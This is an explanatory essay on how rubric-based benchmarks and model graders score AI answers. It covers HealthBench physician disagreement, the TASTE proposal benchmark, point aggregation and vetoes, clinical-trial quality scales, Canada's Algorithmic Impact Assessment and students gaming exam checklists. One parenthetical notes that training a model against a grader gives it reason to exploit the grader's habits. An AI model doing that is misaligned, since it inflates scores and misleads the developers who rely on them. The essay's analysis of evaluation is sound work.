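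However, it also judged the original text unsupported in 55.3% of pairs. Nobody had verified o3's original answers, so some of these flags may mark real errors rather than false alarms. Until someone checks, a developer can't tell whether the system is finding mistakes or just flagging a lot of sentences. A more thorough fact-checker would have produced about 170 claims per answer, too many for the team to verify.

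### When criteria anticipate the criticism

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) gives a much more favourable picture of fixed criteria. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers, 15 in all, and said what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. An AI model drafted detailed rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists corrected them. AI agents then carried out the research and wrote 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions.

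To test the rubrics, the researchers gave each original paper's author three AI-written follow-ups without saying which agent had written them. The author judged whether each follow-up met its goal, listed its main weaknesses as a journal reviewer would, and compared its quality and impact with the original's. The researchers split these comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether any rubric item addressed each one and, if so, whether the model grader had agreed with the author.

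| What the scientist was judging | Criticisms | Some item addressed it | Grader agreed, where an item did | Addressed and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Main weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It is the one to compare with a score, because a rubric item that addresses a weakness is of little use if the grader then decides the paper doesn't have that weakness. Even so, 78% is impressive for criteria written before anyone had seen the papers. The result for quality and impact is much less certain, because most of the missed criticisms came from a few papers that the scientists commented on at length.

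Lee and colleagues started from the scientists' criticisms, so these figures don't show how often the grader faulted something the scientists thought was fine. A grader that failed every item would have agreed with nearly every criticism. The Oxford study graded an unaltered version of every answer, so a grader would have gained nothing by failing everything.

The two studies also measure coverage differently. Lee and colleagues count a criticism as covered if some rubric item addresses it, whether or not the score changes. The nearest equivalent in *When Rubrics Fail* is the share of planted errors for which a relevant specific criterion existed, which was 34%. That is still far below 94%, and the kind of fault probably accounts for much of the difference. A reviewer's main complaints about a paper tend to concern major elements that are missing or inadequate, such as a comparison with earlier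 methods, and a scientist can list those in advance. A wrong dose is a small detail that nobody asked for, so it is harder to anticipate. The scientists had also set the conditions for the papers they criticised, which were about their own projects, so the same priorities shaped both the rubric and the criticisms. HealthBench's physicians had no influence over which errors the Oxford team would plant.

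The graders also had different evidence. In *Into the Unknown*, the grader could inspect the agents' code and logs as well as the finished paper. One general requirement was that every number in a paper must trace back to a logged result. The grader could check this without knowing the right answer, even for numbers nobody could have predicted. *Into the Unknown* found that 85 of the 135 papers reported numbers that contradicted the evidence. To check doses in a similar way, a medical grader would need something like a reliable drug reference, for which a general web search is only a rough substitute.

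Better records wouldn't help with some of the criticisms that the rubrics missed. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. Two rubric items addressed this, and the grader was confident that the paper satisfied both because it compared the method with several earlier ones. The scientist knew about those comparisons, but the comparisons didn't explain why the new method took the form it did.

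## What happens to disagreement when a model does the grading

The scientist who thought a paper failed to motivate its method could have argued the point with a human reviewer, and one of them might have changed their mind. The model grader marked both items as met. Nobody can argue with a grader over every item in a benchmark, so developers decide in advance whether to trust it, usually by checking how often it agrees with experts.

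### How developers validate a model grader

Experts first grade a sample of responses by hand, marking each criterion as met or not met. The model then grades the same responses, and the developers compare the two sets of grades. *Idea2Plan* (2025), which tests whether models can turn a research idea into a plan, includes a separate set of expert grades for this comparison, because grading every plan by hand would be unrealistic. Because experts sometimes disagree, developers usually accept a grader that agrees with experts about as often as the experts agree with each other.

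HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, meets this standard. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria they graded as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1 instead of simple agreement. Macro F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, and a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

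Matching the rate at which experts agree with each other is easier than it sounds. Suppose two physicians grade 100 cases, agreeing on 80 and disagreeing on 20. On each of those 20, a yes-or-no grader must agree with one of the physicians.

| Compared with a physician | Matches on 80 clear cases | Average matches on 20 disputed cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other physician | 80 | 0 | 80% |
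| Grader that gets every clear case right | 80 | 10 | 90% |
| Grader that gets 10 clear cases wrong | 70 | 10 | 80% |

The last grader passes, even though it contradicts both physicians on ten cases where they agreed.

A pass also doesn't show who dissented or why. Each HealthBench judgment includes a criterion, a conversation, a response and a physician's grade, but not the physician's reason for the grade. The physicians are anonymous, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess their specialties from the cases they graded. If a few kidney specialists objected to a drug that everyone else accepted, their objections would appear only as a handful of mismatches among thousands. On a NASA review board, by contrast, one member's concern stays open until that member accepts the answer.

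Some developers remove disagreement before they test the grader. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as law and finance, excludes tasks that rely on subjective preference and requires every criterion to be clearly true or false. Its experts write reasons for their grades, and the model grader gets one graded answer with those reasons as an example. But senior experts first filter out what the paper calls "idiosyncratic biases". Some of these are surely mistakes, but an expert can also hold an unusual view because they have seen something the others haven't. The grader's agreement rate with experts exceeds its disagreement rate by 52 percentage points, which would mean 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties.

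### Where physicians' disagreements come from

Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. They analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response.

The analysis splits the variance in whether a label was "met" or "not met" by source. Differences between physicians, such as how strictly they grade, accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria, such as how hard they are to meet, accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was tied to neither.

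The 81.8% includes ordinary differences between responses as well as unexplained disagreement between physicians. If one response tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, the labels can vary even when physicians agree completely about both. The published figures allow a rough separation of the two. Two physicians grading the same case disagree about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no labels the variance is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so roughly 60% of it comes from physicians disagreeing about the same response.

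Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of that disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and a statistical model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than guessing.

Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate consensus process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, but on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded.

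The result for genuine medical uncertainty is surprising, but perhaps physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled agree that a good response should say so. When context is missing, each physician has to imagine the patient, and they may imagine different ones. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Physicians disagreed most about criteria for seeking context, on 30.0% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling in the details missing from the test conversations. That would probably raise agreement, but the benchmark would no longer test whether a model asks for those details. Real patients leave things out, and a good assistant should notice.

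### How a yes-or-no label turns a reason into noise

Suppose a user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a sore back and gives no age or medical history. The assistant says yes, at the usual dose. One physician marks the criterion "gives safe advice" as met because ibuprofen is fine for most adults. Another marks it as not met because the user might have kidney disease and the assistant didn't ask.

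If the two physicians talked, they might soon agree that the assistant should have asked one more question. But the dataset contains only a 1 and a 0, and it would contain the same two numbers if the second physician had misread the response. An analyst can't tell a reasoned objection from a slip, so both end up in the unexplained variance, which researchers often call noise.

Majority voting seldom settles a disagreement, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, who tie whenever they disagree. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unknown how often physicians contradict themselves, and therefore what share of the disagreements come from reasoned differences.

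### Grading facts and grading tone

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models give good advice on digital privacy, safety and security. It uses 450 rewritten questions from Reddit, such as how to recover a locked account or get a video taken down. For each question, one expert wrote factual criteria and a second expert checked them. The researchers then added delivery criteria, such as relevance and tone, which were the same for every question. Tone matters because someone whose account has just been hacked may already be under stress.

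A researcher graded one model's response to each question and settled any disagreements with a colleague. The team then compared these scores with those from an automatic rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found a correlation of 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on delivery criteria. Nolan and Burke found a similar gap when models graded medical students' interviews.

Meiklejohn and colleagues attribute the gap to the delivery criteria being more subjective, and say both the model and the researchers may have applied them inconsistently. The researchers reached 0.78 by having the model explain its decisions and rewriting the criteria where its interpretation differed from theirs, until the correlation stopped improving. Because they settled their own disagreements first, 0.78 can't be compared with how closely two researchers would have matched if each had graded alone. The model might be poor at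 judging tone, or about as good as a second person.

### Choosing between research proposals

Judging which research is worth doing leaves even more room for disagreement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

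| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Choosing at random would give about 50% agreement. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, which they credit to discussion combined with selecting strongly confident judgments. The table suggests that much of the rise came from the selection, since discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Discussion seems to have made strong confidence a better guide to agreement, although the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

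Unlike HealthBench's labels, the recorded discussions showed why people disagreed. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can clear up problems like these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. So at least 44% of the disagreements were differences of judgment, if the model sorted them correctly.

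One pair of researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, leave detectable traces. One valued it as a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other's reasons but barely changed their rankings.

The benchmark leaves out close calls like this. It keeps only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and it limits how often a proposal can appear. These rules left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. But on 16 of the 92 pairs, the other two researchers' scores mostly favoured the proposal marked worse in the answer key, so a model that agreed with them would be marked wrong.

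The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so most models' results were indistinguishable from guessing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 (59%) and Anthropic's Opus 5 (51%), both released after Fable 5, did no better.

Some of these failures have little to do with the merits of the research. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by as much as 25 percentage points on average. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different questions but only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised its score on those 18 pairs to 47%.

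The comparison with people isn't quite fair either. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before settling their scores, while the models couldn't. One of the paper's authors replied that models with enough time to reason shouldn't need a staged discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their scores. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is too little for a considered opinion.

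Agreement with experts matters less when an experiment can show who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. But TasteVal supplies the problem and tests how well a model investigates it, while TASTE is about which proposal is more worthwhile, which no experiment of a few hours can settle.

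### Are experts a better standard?

Defenders of model graders can reply that expert panels are inconsistent too. In earlier research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists matched the reference diagnosis for 75.3% of breast biopsies, but for only 48% of borderline ones. When the same pathologists read a borderline biopsy again, they repeated their own diagnosis 53% of the time. Fatigue doesn't affect a model grader, and it applies one set of instructions to every response. That is an advantage when comparing systems, because no system loses points for being assigned a strict examiner.

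In HealthBench, though, strict examiners weren't the main problem. Physicians differed so little in overall strictness that applying one level of strictness would remove very little of their disagreement. Where they split over a particular response, a consistent grader takes one side every time. If most splits come from slips, that is an improvement. If they come from reasoned differences, the grader repeats one side's view thousands of times, and the other side's view disappears from the score. A panel's errors can partly cancel out, but a single grader's habits affect every result. (A developer who trains a model against that grader gives the model a reason to exploit those habits.)

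Graders aren't fully consistent in practice either, as the effect of reversing the proposals and the Oxford team's regrading of HealthBench answers both show.

### Keeping the spread of opinions

A score can include the disagreement. If three of five experts mark a criterion as met, a benchmark can store 0.6 instead of rounding it up to "yes". The grader then gives a probability that the criterion is met, and developers measure how far it is from the experts' share:

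error = (grader's probability − share of experts who said "met")²

If three of five experts said yes on a case, a grader that assigns yes a probability of 1 has a squared error of 0.16, and one that assigns it 0.6 has an error of zero. If all five said yes, the first grader has no error and the second has an error of 0.16. To do well on both cases, a grader has to predict which cases divide experts.

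Finding out whether physicians are divided on a criterion or one physician holds a rare view requires more than two experts per case, because two can disagree in either situation. If 90% of physicians would mark a criterion as met, two chosen at random would still disagree 18% of the time, compared with half the time if physicians were evenly divided.

An easier option, which Borgohain and Mariathas also recommend, is to report results on agreed and disputed cases separately. This would show that the grader in the earlier example got ten clear cases wrong. Baig and colleagues split the results of the models they tested in a similar way. Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 64% of the 63 pairs where the other researchers supported the answer key and in 56% of the 16 where they opposed it. In the second group, a correct answer means siding with one researcher against two others, so it isn't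 clearly a sign of better judgment.

Jury learning, another method that Borgohain and Mariathas mention, keeps track of who holds which view. A model learns to predict how each rater would label a response, and the developer chooses whose predicted votes count. A hospital could give kidney specialists more seats on the jury when the question concerns a drug that can damage the kidneys. The developer has to justify that choice openly, whereas in a majority vote the balance of views depends on who happened to be hired as a rater.

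None of these methods preserves the reasons unless someone writes them down, as the researchers in TASTE did in comments on the proposals. Other safety researchers can request those comments along with the ratings, but a model's accuracy on the benchmark depends only on which proposal it picks.

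## How adding up the answers changes the verdict

Even if experts and graders agreed on every criterion, someone would still have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose that in one test case, a user wants to clear a blocked drain. Four criteria are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 points. An answer loses 8 points if it tells the user to mix bleach with an acid drain cleaner, which releases toxic chlorine gas.

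| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a method that clears the drain | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to call a plumber | +6 | Yes | No |
| Recommends gloves and an open window | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to prevent another blockage | +2 | Yes | No |
| Tells the user to mix bleach with an acid cleaner | −8 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **12 of 20** | **12 of 20** |

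The grading is correct and the scores are equal, but one of these answers could put the user in hospital.

### Compensation, weights and vetoes

Adding up points lets good results on some criteria compensate for a bad result on another. Answer A earns 8 points for advice about plumbers and prevention that B leaves out, and those points exactly cancel the penalty. Compensation is often reasonable. For example, a reviewer might forgive a long answer for being unusually clear. It isn't reasonable here, because advice about plumbers doesn't reduce the danger of breathing chlorine.

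The weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. With a penalty of 10 points, A would score 10 and fall behind B. But a criterion's effect on the ranking also depends on how much answers differ on it, so a team can give its most important criterion the most points and it may still hardly affect which model comes first. If 99% of answers meet the 8-point criterion and half meet the 2-point one, the 2-point criterion creates more of the spread in scores (a standard deviation of 1.0 points, against 0.8).

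A threshold turns the score into a verdict. With a pass mark of 12, both answers pass, and with a pass mark of 13, both fail. No pass mark can separate them. For every dangerous answer to fail, the penalty has to be large enough to sink an otherwise perfect one:

penalty > maximum positive points − pass mark

Here the penalty would have to be more than 8 points, so the current penalty is one point too small. A 9-point penalty would work until somebody added a fifth criterion worth 5 points. If the pass mark stayed at 60%, passing would then take 15 points out of 25, and the penalty would have to be more than 10.

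A veto avoids this problem, because an answer with a dangerous instruction fails whatever else it contains. Under the current web accessibility guidelines, for example, a page that fails one criterion doesn't conform. But a veto makes the verdict depend on a single yes-or-no judgment. Suppose a model grader wrongly sees danger in 2% of safe answers. With the 8-point penalty, these mistakes would lower a perfectly safe model's score by an average of 0.16 points per answer. If a single dangerous answer out of 100 disqualified a model, the same safe model would have an 87% chance of being disqualified (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, if the mistakes are independent). Real graders can be much worse, as the Oxford team found when GPT-4.1 flagged 29 of 30 genuine studies as fabricated. So it makes sense to have a person check each veto before it counts, which is practical as long as vetoes are rare.

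Averaging can also hide a veto. If a veto reduces a dangerous answer's score to zero, a model that gives 99 perfect answers and one dangerous answer still averages 99%. It ranks above a model that gives 100 safe answers averaging 90%. To show that a model gave dangerous answers, the benchmark would have to report the number of them separately.

### Twenty-five scales for the same trials

Medical researchers discovered decades ago how much a conclusion can depend on the way they add up scores for a study's quality. When they combine several clinical trials in a meta-analysis, they often check whether the better trials agree with the worse ones. One way is to give each trial points for features of good research, add them up and compare the trials with high and low totals.

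In 1999 Jüni and colleagues applied 25 of these quality scales to the same 17 trials. The trials compared low-molecular-weight heparin, a blood thinner, with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. The researchers measured the difference as a relative risk:

relative risk = share of patients who get clots on low-molecular-weight heparin ÷ share who get clots on standard heparin

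If 6 of 100 patients get clots on the first drug and 10 of 100 on the second, the relative risk is 0.6, which means the risk is 40% lower on the first drug. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. The table shows the lowest and highest estimates from the 25 scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trials | Lowest relative risk | Highest relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, according to the scale | 0.63 (0.44 to 0.90) | 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21) |
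| Low quality, according to the scale | 0.52 (0.24 to 1.09) | 1.13 (0.70 to 1.82) |

Depending on the scale, the high-quality trials showed either a 37% reduction in risk or a 10% reduction that could easily be due to chance. With six scales, low-molecular-weight heparin was significantly better in the low-quality trials but not in the high-quality ones. A reader would probably conclude that poor research had created the apparent benefit. With seven other scales the pattern was reversed, and the reader would conclude that the benefit was real and poor research had obscured it. The remaining 12 scales gave similar estimates for both groups.

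The scales disagree partly because they add up different kinds of things. *Quality of studies included*, a discussion of trial quality, notes that many scales contain items that have little to do with whether a result is valid. For example, a trial may earn points because its researchers calculated in advance how many patients they needed, which affects precision, or because they clearly described who could take part, which helps a doctor judge whether the result applies to other patients. A trial with a serious source of bias can make up lost points by being well described, much as answer A did with its advice about plumbers.

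Jüni and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the total scores and the size of the treatment effect. They then tested three features of the trials separately. Two, how well a trial concealed which treatment the next patient would get and how it handled patients who dropped out, made no significant difference either. The third was open outcome assessment, in which the people deciding whether a patient has a clot know which drug the patient received. Trials with open assessment exaggerated the benefit of low-molecular-weight heparin by 35% on average.

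That result is a good argument for looking at features one by one, but it is fragile. The confidence interval runs from 1% to 57%, and the p-value of 0.046 wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for testing three features. *Quality of studies included* cites a later analysis of 276 trials that found no association between the treatment effect and either double blinding or concealment of treatment allocation. The stronger finding is that a researcher could reach opposite conclusions from the same 17 trials by choosing a different scale.

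Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000) had updated their checklist since publishing a version in 1991, and in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* they objected that Jüni and colleagues had tested the old version. They said this gave an unfair picture of how research groups had developed, but agreed that readers should be critical of how much checklists differ in content and results. The objection seems fair, but it concerns only one of the 25 scales. An updated scale might well be better, but a researcher would still have to justify choosing it over the others.

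Jüni and colleagues recommended assessing each relevant feature separately and exploring how it affects the results. *PEDro's bias* (2012), named after a scale for rating physiotherapy trials, advises against using summary quality scores in meta-analysis at all. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, now uses a tool that rates each source of bias separately.

### Splitting criteria without changing their total

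Dixit and Hosseini split bundled criteria into equally weighted parts and found that scores on medical AI benchmarks also depend on how the points are arranged. The table shows how splitting changes a six-point criterion with three parts.

| Original criterion | What the response does | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 for at least one of three things | One of them | +6 | +2 |
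| +6 for all of three things | Two of them | 0 | +4 |
| −6 for at least one of three harmful things | One of them | −6 | −2 |

An "all of" criterion gives no points if any part is missing. Splitting it into separate criteria lets the parts that are present compensate for the missing one.

Because the first two rows move in opposite directions, Dixit and Hosseini could rule out the possibility that the grader was just stricter the second time. A stricter grader would have lowered scores on HealthBench Professional for both kinds of split, but only the "at least one of" splits lowered them. The researchers' software could divide 219 "at least one of" criteria, and in 52 of those cases one model's responses satisfied exactly one part, as in the first row of the table.

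The largest drop from splitting "at least one of" criteria was 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations, when GPT-5.4 graded responses from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The drop depended heavily on the grader, and was 8.4 points when Flash-Lite graded its own responses. Across the whole benchmark, the drops were smaller, from 3.1 to 6.0 points, because only some conversations contain such a criterion.

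These comparisons used different graders for different models, so the researchers also had two graders score all six models. Splitting every bundle lowered the scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points. All the models lost similar amounts, so the ranking didn't change under either grader. When the researchers added a seventh model, which had answered fewer of the questions, two models swapped places under one grader, but only 0.3 points had separated them.

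Small drops in score can still change whether a model meets a pass mark. Under one grader, the two best models' scores fell after the split, from 54.2% to 51.7% and from 53.3% to 51.2%. A hospital that required 52% would have accepted both models before the split and neither afterwards, although their answers had not changed.

The effect also varies between benchmarks, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it. On LiveMedBench it was less than one point even on the affected cases. On MentalHealthBench, splitting every bundle raised the scores of all four models under one grader and of three under the other, by up to 1.75 points. The likely reason is that 53% of MentalHealthBench's "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. When a penalty is split, a response that does only one of the harmful things loses fewer points.

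Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark writers to split bundled requirements into separate items and divide the points among them. This seems sensible when each part is useful by itself, but it shouldn't be a general rule. A criterion might reward telling a patient either to call an ambulance or to go to an emergency department. Either instruction may be enough, but splitting the criterion would halve the credit for an answer that clearly gives one of them. It would also reward an answer for listing both, and rewarding that kind of thoroughness lowered experienced doctors' scores on clinical checklists.

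Splitting penalties can be worse. Suppose the drain benchmark deducted 8 points for advice to mix bleach with acid, ammonia or alcohol. If that penalty were split equally among the three mixtures, an answer recommending one of them would lose only about 2.7 points, though the advice would be just as poisonous. Answer A would then score 17.3 out of 20.

### Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions

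Canadian federal departments must complete an ethics questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit or a permit. The questions include whether the effects of a decision are reversible and whether the people affected can challenge it. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) notes that the process relies on self-assessment, so the department proposing a system answers the questions about it.

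A formula then places the system in one of four impact levels. The rule, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, works as follows in the version of May 2026. Answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Answers to 41 questions about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to manage those risks, add up to at most 77. The mitigation score affects the result only if it reaches 80% of its maximum:

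- below 80%, current score = raw score
- at 80% or above, current score = raw score × 0.85

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I covers 0 to 25%, Level II 26 to 50%, Level III 51 to 75% and Level IV 76 to 100%.

A department whose system has a raw score of 90 needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, because the threshold is 80 per cent of 77, or 61.6.

| Mitigation points | Share of maximum | Current score | Share of 169 | Impact level |
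|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79.2% | 90 | 53.3% | III |
| 62 | 80.5% | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |

One extra mitigation point moves the system down a level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but allows systems at Levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed many amendments but kept this division. So a department with 62 mitigation points could let the system refuse applications automatically, while a department with 61 would need an official to make each final decision.

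There is a reasonable case for giving some credit for safeguards, because a good appeals process reduces the harm from a wrong refusal and a log of the system's decisions helps officials find the mistake. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and at most raw scores it doesn't change the level at all. A system moves from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is between about 87 and 99. Some duties, such as consulting lawyers and monitoring outcomes, apply at every level. But the sudden jump at 80% is hard to justify. In an assessment of a workflow tool by Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), the raw score was 52 and the mitigation score was 35, but the safeguards left the current score at 52.

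An expert reviewer may also catch inflated answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, at least one expert must review any system at Level II or above, and begins by checking the answers against the available information to confirm the level. Level I systems don't need peer review. A system with a raw score between 44 and 49 starts at Level II but drops to Level I if its department claims at least 62 mitigation points, so no expert has to check the answers that earned those points. The department still has to publish the assessment, but an outside reader may not have the evidence to test it.

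At the design stage, many of the mitigation questions are about plans. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about whether a department will consult the people most affected and whether it will test its data for bias. The department must complete the assessment again before launch, when the same questions are about what it has done.

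Compensation affects the risk questions too. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, those about impact up to 52, and the one about the type of decision up to 8. The impact questions include how badly a decision could harm someone's rights, health or income, and whether the harm is permanent. A system that received every point for impact and type of decision but none elsewhere would score 60, or 36%, which is Level II. A real system would score some points elsewhere, but it would need about 27 of the remaining 109 to reach Level III. A veto could stop low scores elsewhere from offsetting a severe impact, for example by requiring a human decision for any system with a "very high" impact on people's rights, regardless of its total score.

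Missing knowledge can lower the total as well. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for risk questions. A team that doesn't know how long the effects of a decision will last has to choose the lowest-scoring duration, presumably "brief".

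Adding questions can lower a system's level even if its existing answers stay the same. When a user commented on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code, the maximum raw score was 126 and Level II ended at 63 points, so a system with 64 points was at Level III. The maximum is now 169, and the same 64 points would put the system at Level II. It would need about 23 more points from the added questions to return to Level III.

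Treasury Board officials set the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. They defend the score as a way to match the strictness of the rules to the risk, and it does have an advantage over letting each department choose its own safeguards. But the supporting documents can be more useful than the score to the people affected. Kaye interviewed William Tao, an immigration lawyer and critic of the process, who was surprised to find a detailed analysis published alongside the assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. The analysis helped Tao and other lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants, which they couldn't have worked out from an impact level.

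## How people and organisations adapt to being scored

People can respond to a score by improving the work itself, by improving only what the scorer counts, or by improving the paperwork. Suppose a Canadian department is two points short of the mitigation threshold that would lower its system's impact level. It could set up a better appeals process, add whichever safeguard earns two points with the least effort, or describe its existing safeguards more favourably.

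Medical students have asked patients questions they considered pointless because each might earn a mark. When software told authors at an AI conference that their checklist answers needed work, many rewrote the explanations on the form, and a few planned to add missing details about their experiments. Any of these responses can raise a score, so the score alone doesn't show which one happened.

### Collecting marks in clinical examinations

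In *Fourth-year medical students’ experiences of diagnostic consultations*, Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019) filmed 12 volunteers at a British medical school in 21 consultations with actors to find out what students think about while they question a patient. The sessions closely resembled an OSCE, an examination made up of timed stations, and a clinician at each station filled in a checklist. Afterwards the students watched their videos and explained their reasoning.

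One student asked some questions only because each might be "a mark on the sheet". Another kept asking questions after working out the problem. A third, hurrying to tick boxes, admitted not always processing the answers. Students also looked for clues in the set-up. One was given an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and assumed it must contain something to find.

The completed checklists wouldn't reveal any of this. The study covered a few volunteers at one school, so it doesn't show how common the habit is. But these sessions weren't formal assessments, so the students were probably repeating what had worked in formal examinations.

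Mahmoud describes research suggesting that the scoring method shapes how students behave. McIlroy and colleagues found that students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions and did better on the checklist. Those who expected broad ratings asked more open questions, paid more attention to their relationship with the patient and did better on the ratings. Students adapted to both methods, but most patients would probably prefer the consultations that broad ratings encouraged.

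Students can also earn marks for expressing sympathy. Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020), in *'I'm sorry to hear that'*, interviewed 19 students at two British medical schools who were training as physician associates, clinicians who work alongside doctors. The students felt pressure to make sympathetic remarks they didn't mean, especially in OSCEs (practical clinical exams), and worried that patients would notice. They preferred to show sympathy by listening, making eye contact or solving the patient's problem.

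Actors who play patients in marked assessments notice how students adapt to being scored. Corrigan, Reid and McKeown (2021), in *‘Why didn’t they see my scars?’*, interviewed seven of these actors in Belfast. One, playing a patient whose mother had died a couple of days earlier, told a student about the death, and the student replied "fantastic!" Another worried about a student who was earning no marks while he comforted a dying patient. The title comes from an actor with two large abdominal scars. A succession of students examined this actor and reported that there were no scars.

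People tend to remember and retell the worst incidents, so these interviews don't show how often they happen. Still, the missed scars are more worrying than an insincere phrase, because the students had learned to recite a normal finding, and a doctor who did that on a ward would put a false statement in a patient's notes.

### What examiners changed

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, runs a practical exam called PLAB 2 for doctors who trained abroad. According to the GMC's *Examiner top tips on how to avoid common errors*, candidates can lose marks for using stock phrases without responding to the patient, and get no credit simply for asking lots of questions. The GMC also warns against "mock empathy" and against handing a tissue to someone who shows no sign of tears.

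The GMC has also changed the marking. Cope and Cullen (2025), in *PLAB External Examiner Report 2025*, say that the station writers have removed checklist-style marking. Examiners now score broad areas of performance, with a written description of what every other mark means. Staff withdraw a station if its pass rate stays unusually high, which suggests that candidates knew about it in advance.

Dropping the checklist can make marking less consistent. According to an analysis of PLAB 2 for the GMC, broad scores gave examiners little specific guidance and could produce very different marks for the same station on different days. The written descriptions are meant to reduce that variation. Cope and Cullen give the examination's average reliability as 0.71, which they consider acceptable.

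Penalising rehearsed behaviour is also risky, because examiners have to guess who is rehearsing. *OSCE rater cognition*, an international study, found that examiners look for signs of authenticity, such as familiarity with how hospital beds work, and that this can affect how strictly they mark. A student who has spent less time on wards, or has worked on different ones, could lose marks for reasons unrelated to the task.

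Doctors who trained abroad may be at a particular disadvantage. In research on the examination for British general practitioners, sounding formulaic was one of the subtle differences between candidates who failed and those who passed (Medical Xpress, 2014). Some candidates who sounded formulaic may have been reciting phrases for marks, and others relying on the English they had learned. According to MDDUS's *Communication problems key for overseas doctors failing MRCGP*, the researchers doubted that a highly standardised simulation was the best way to assess empathy and preferred assessment at work with real patients.

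Laughey and colleagues suggest the smaller change of assessing empathy at only some stations. Students would at least no longer have to express sorrow about a mild headache.

### How an overlay can pass a check and leave a user stuck

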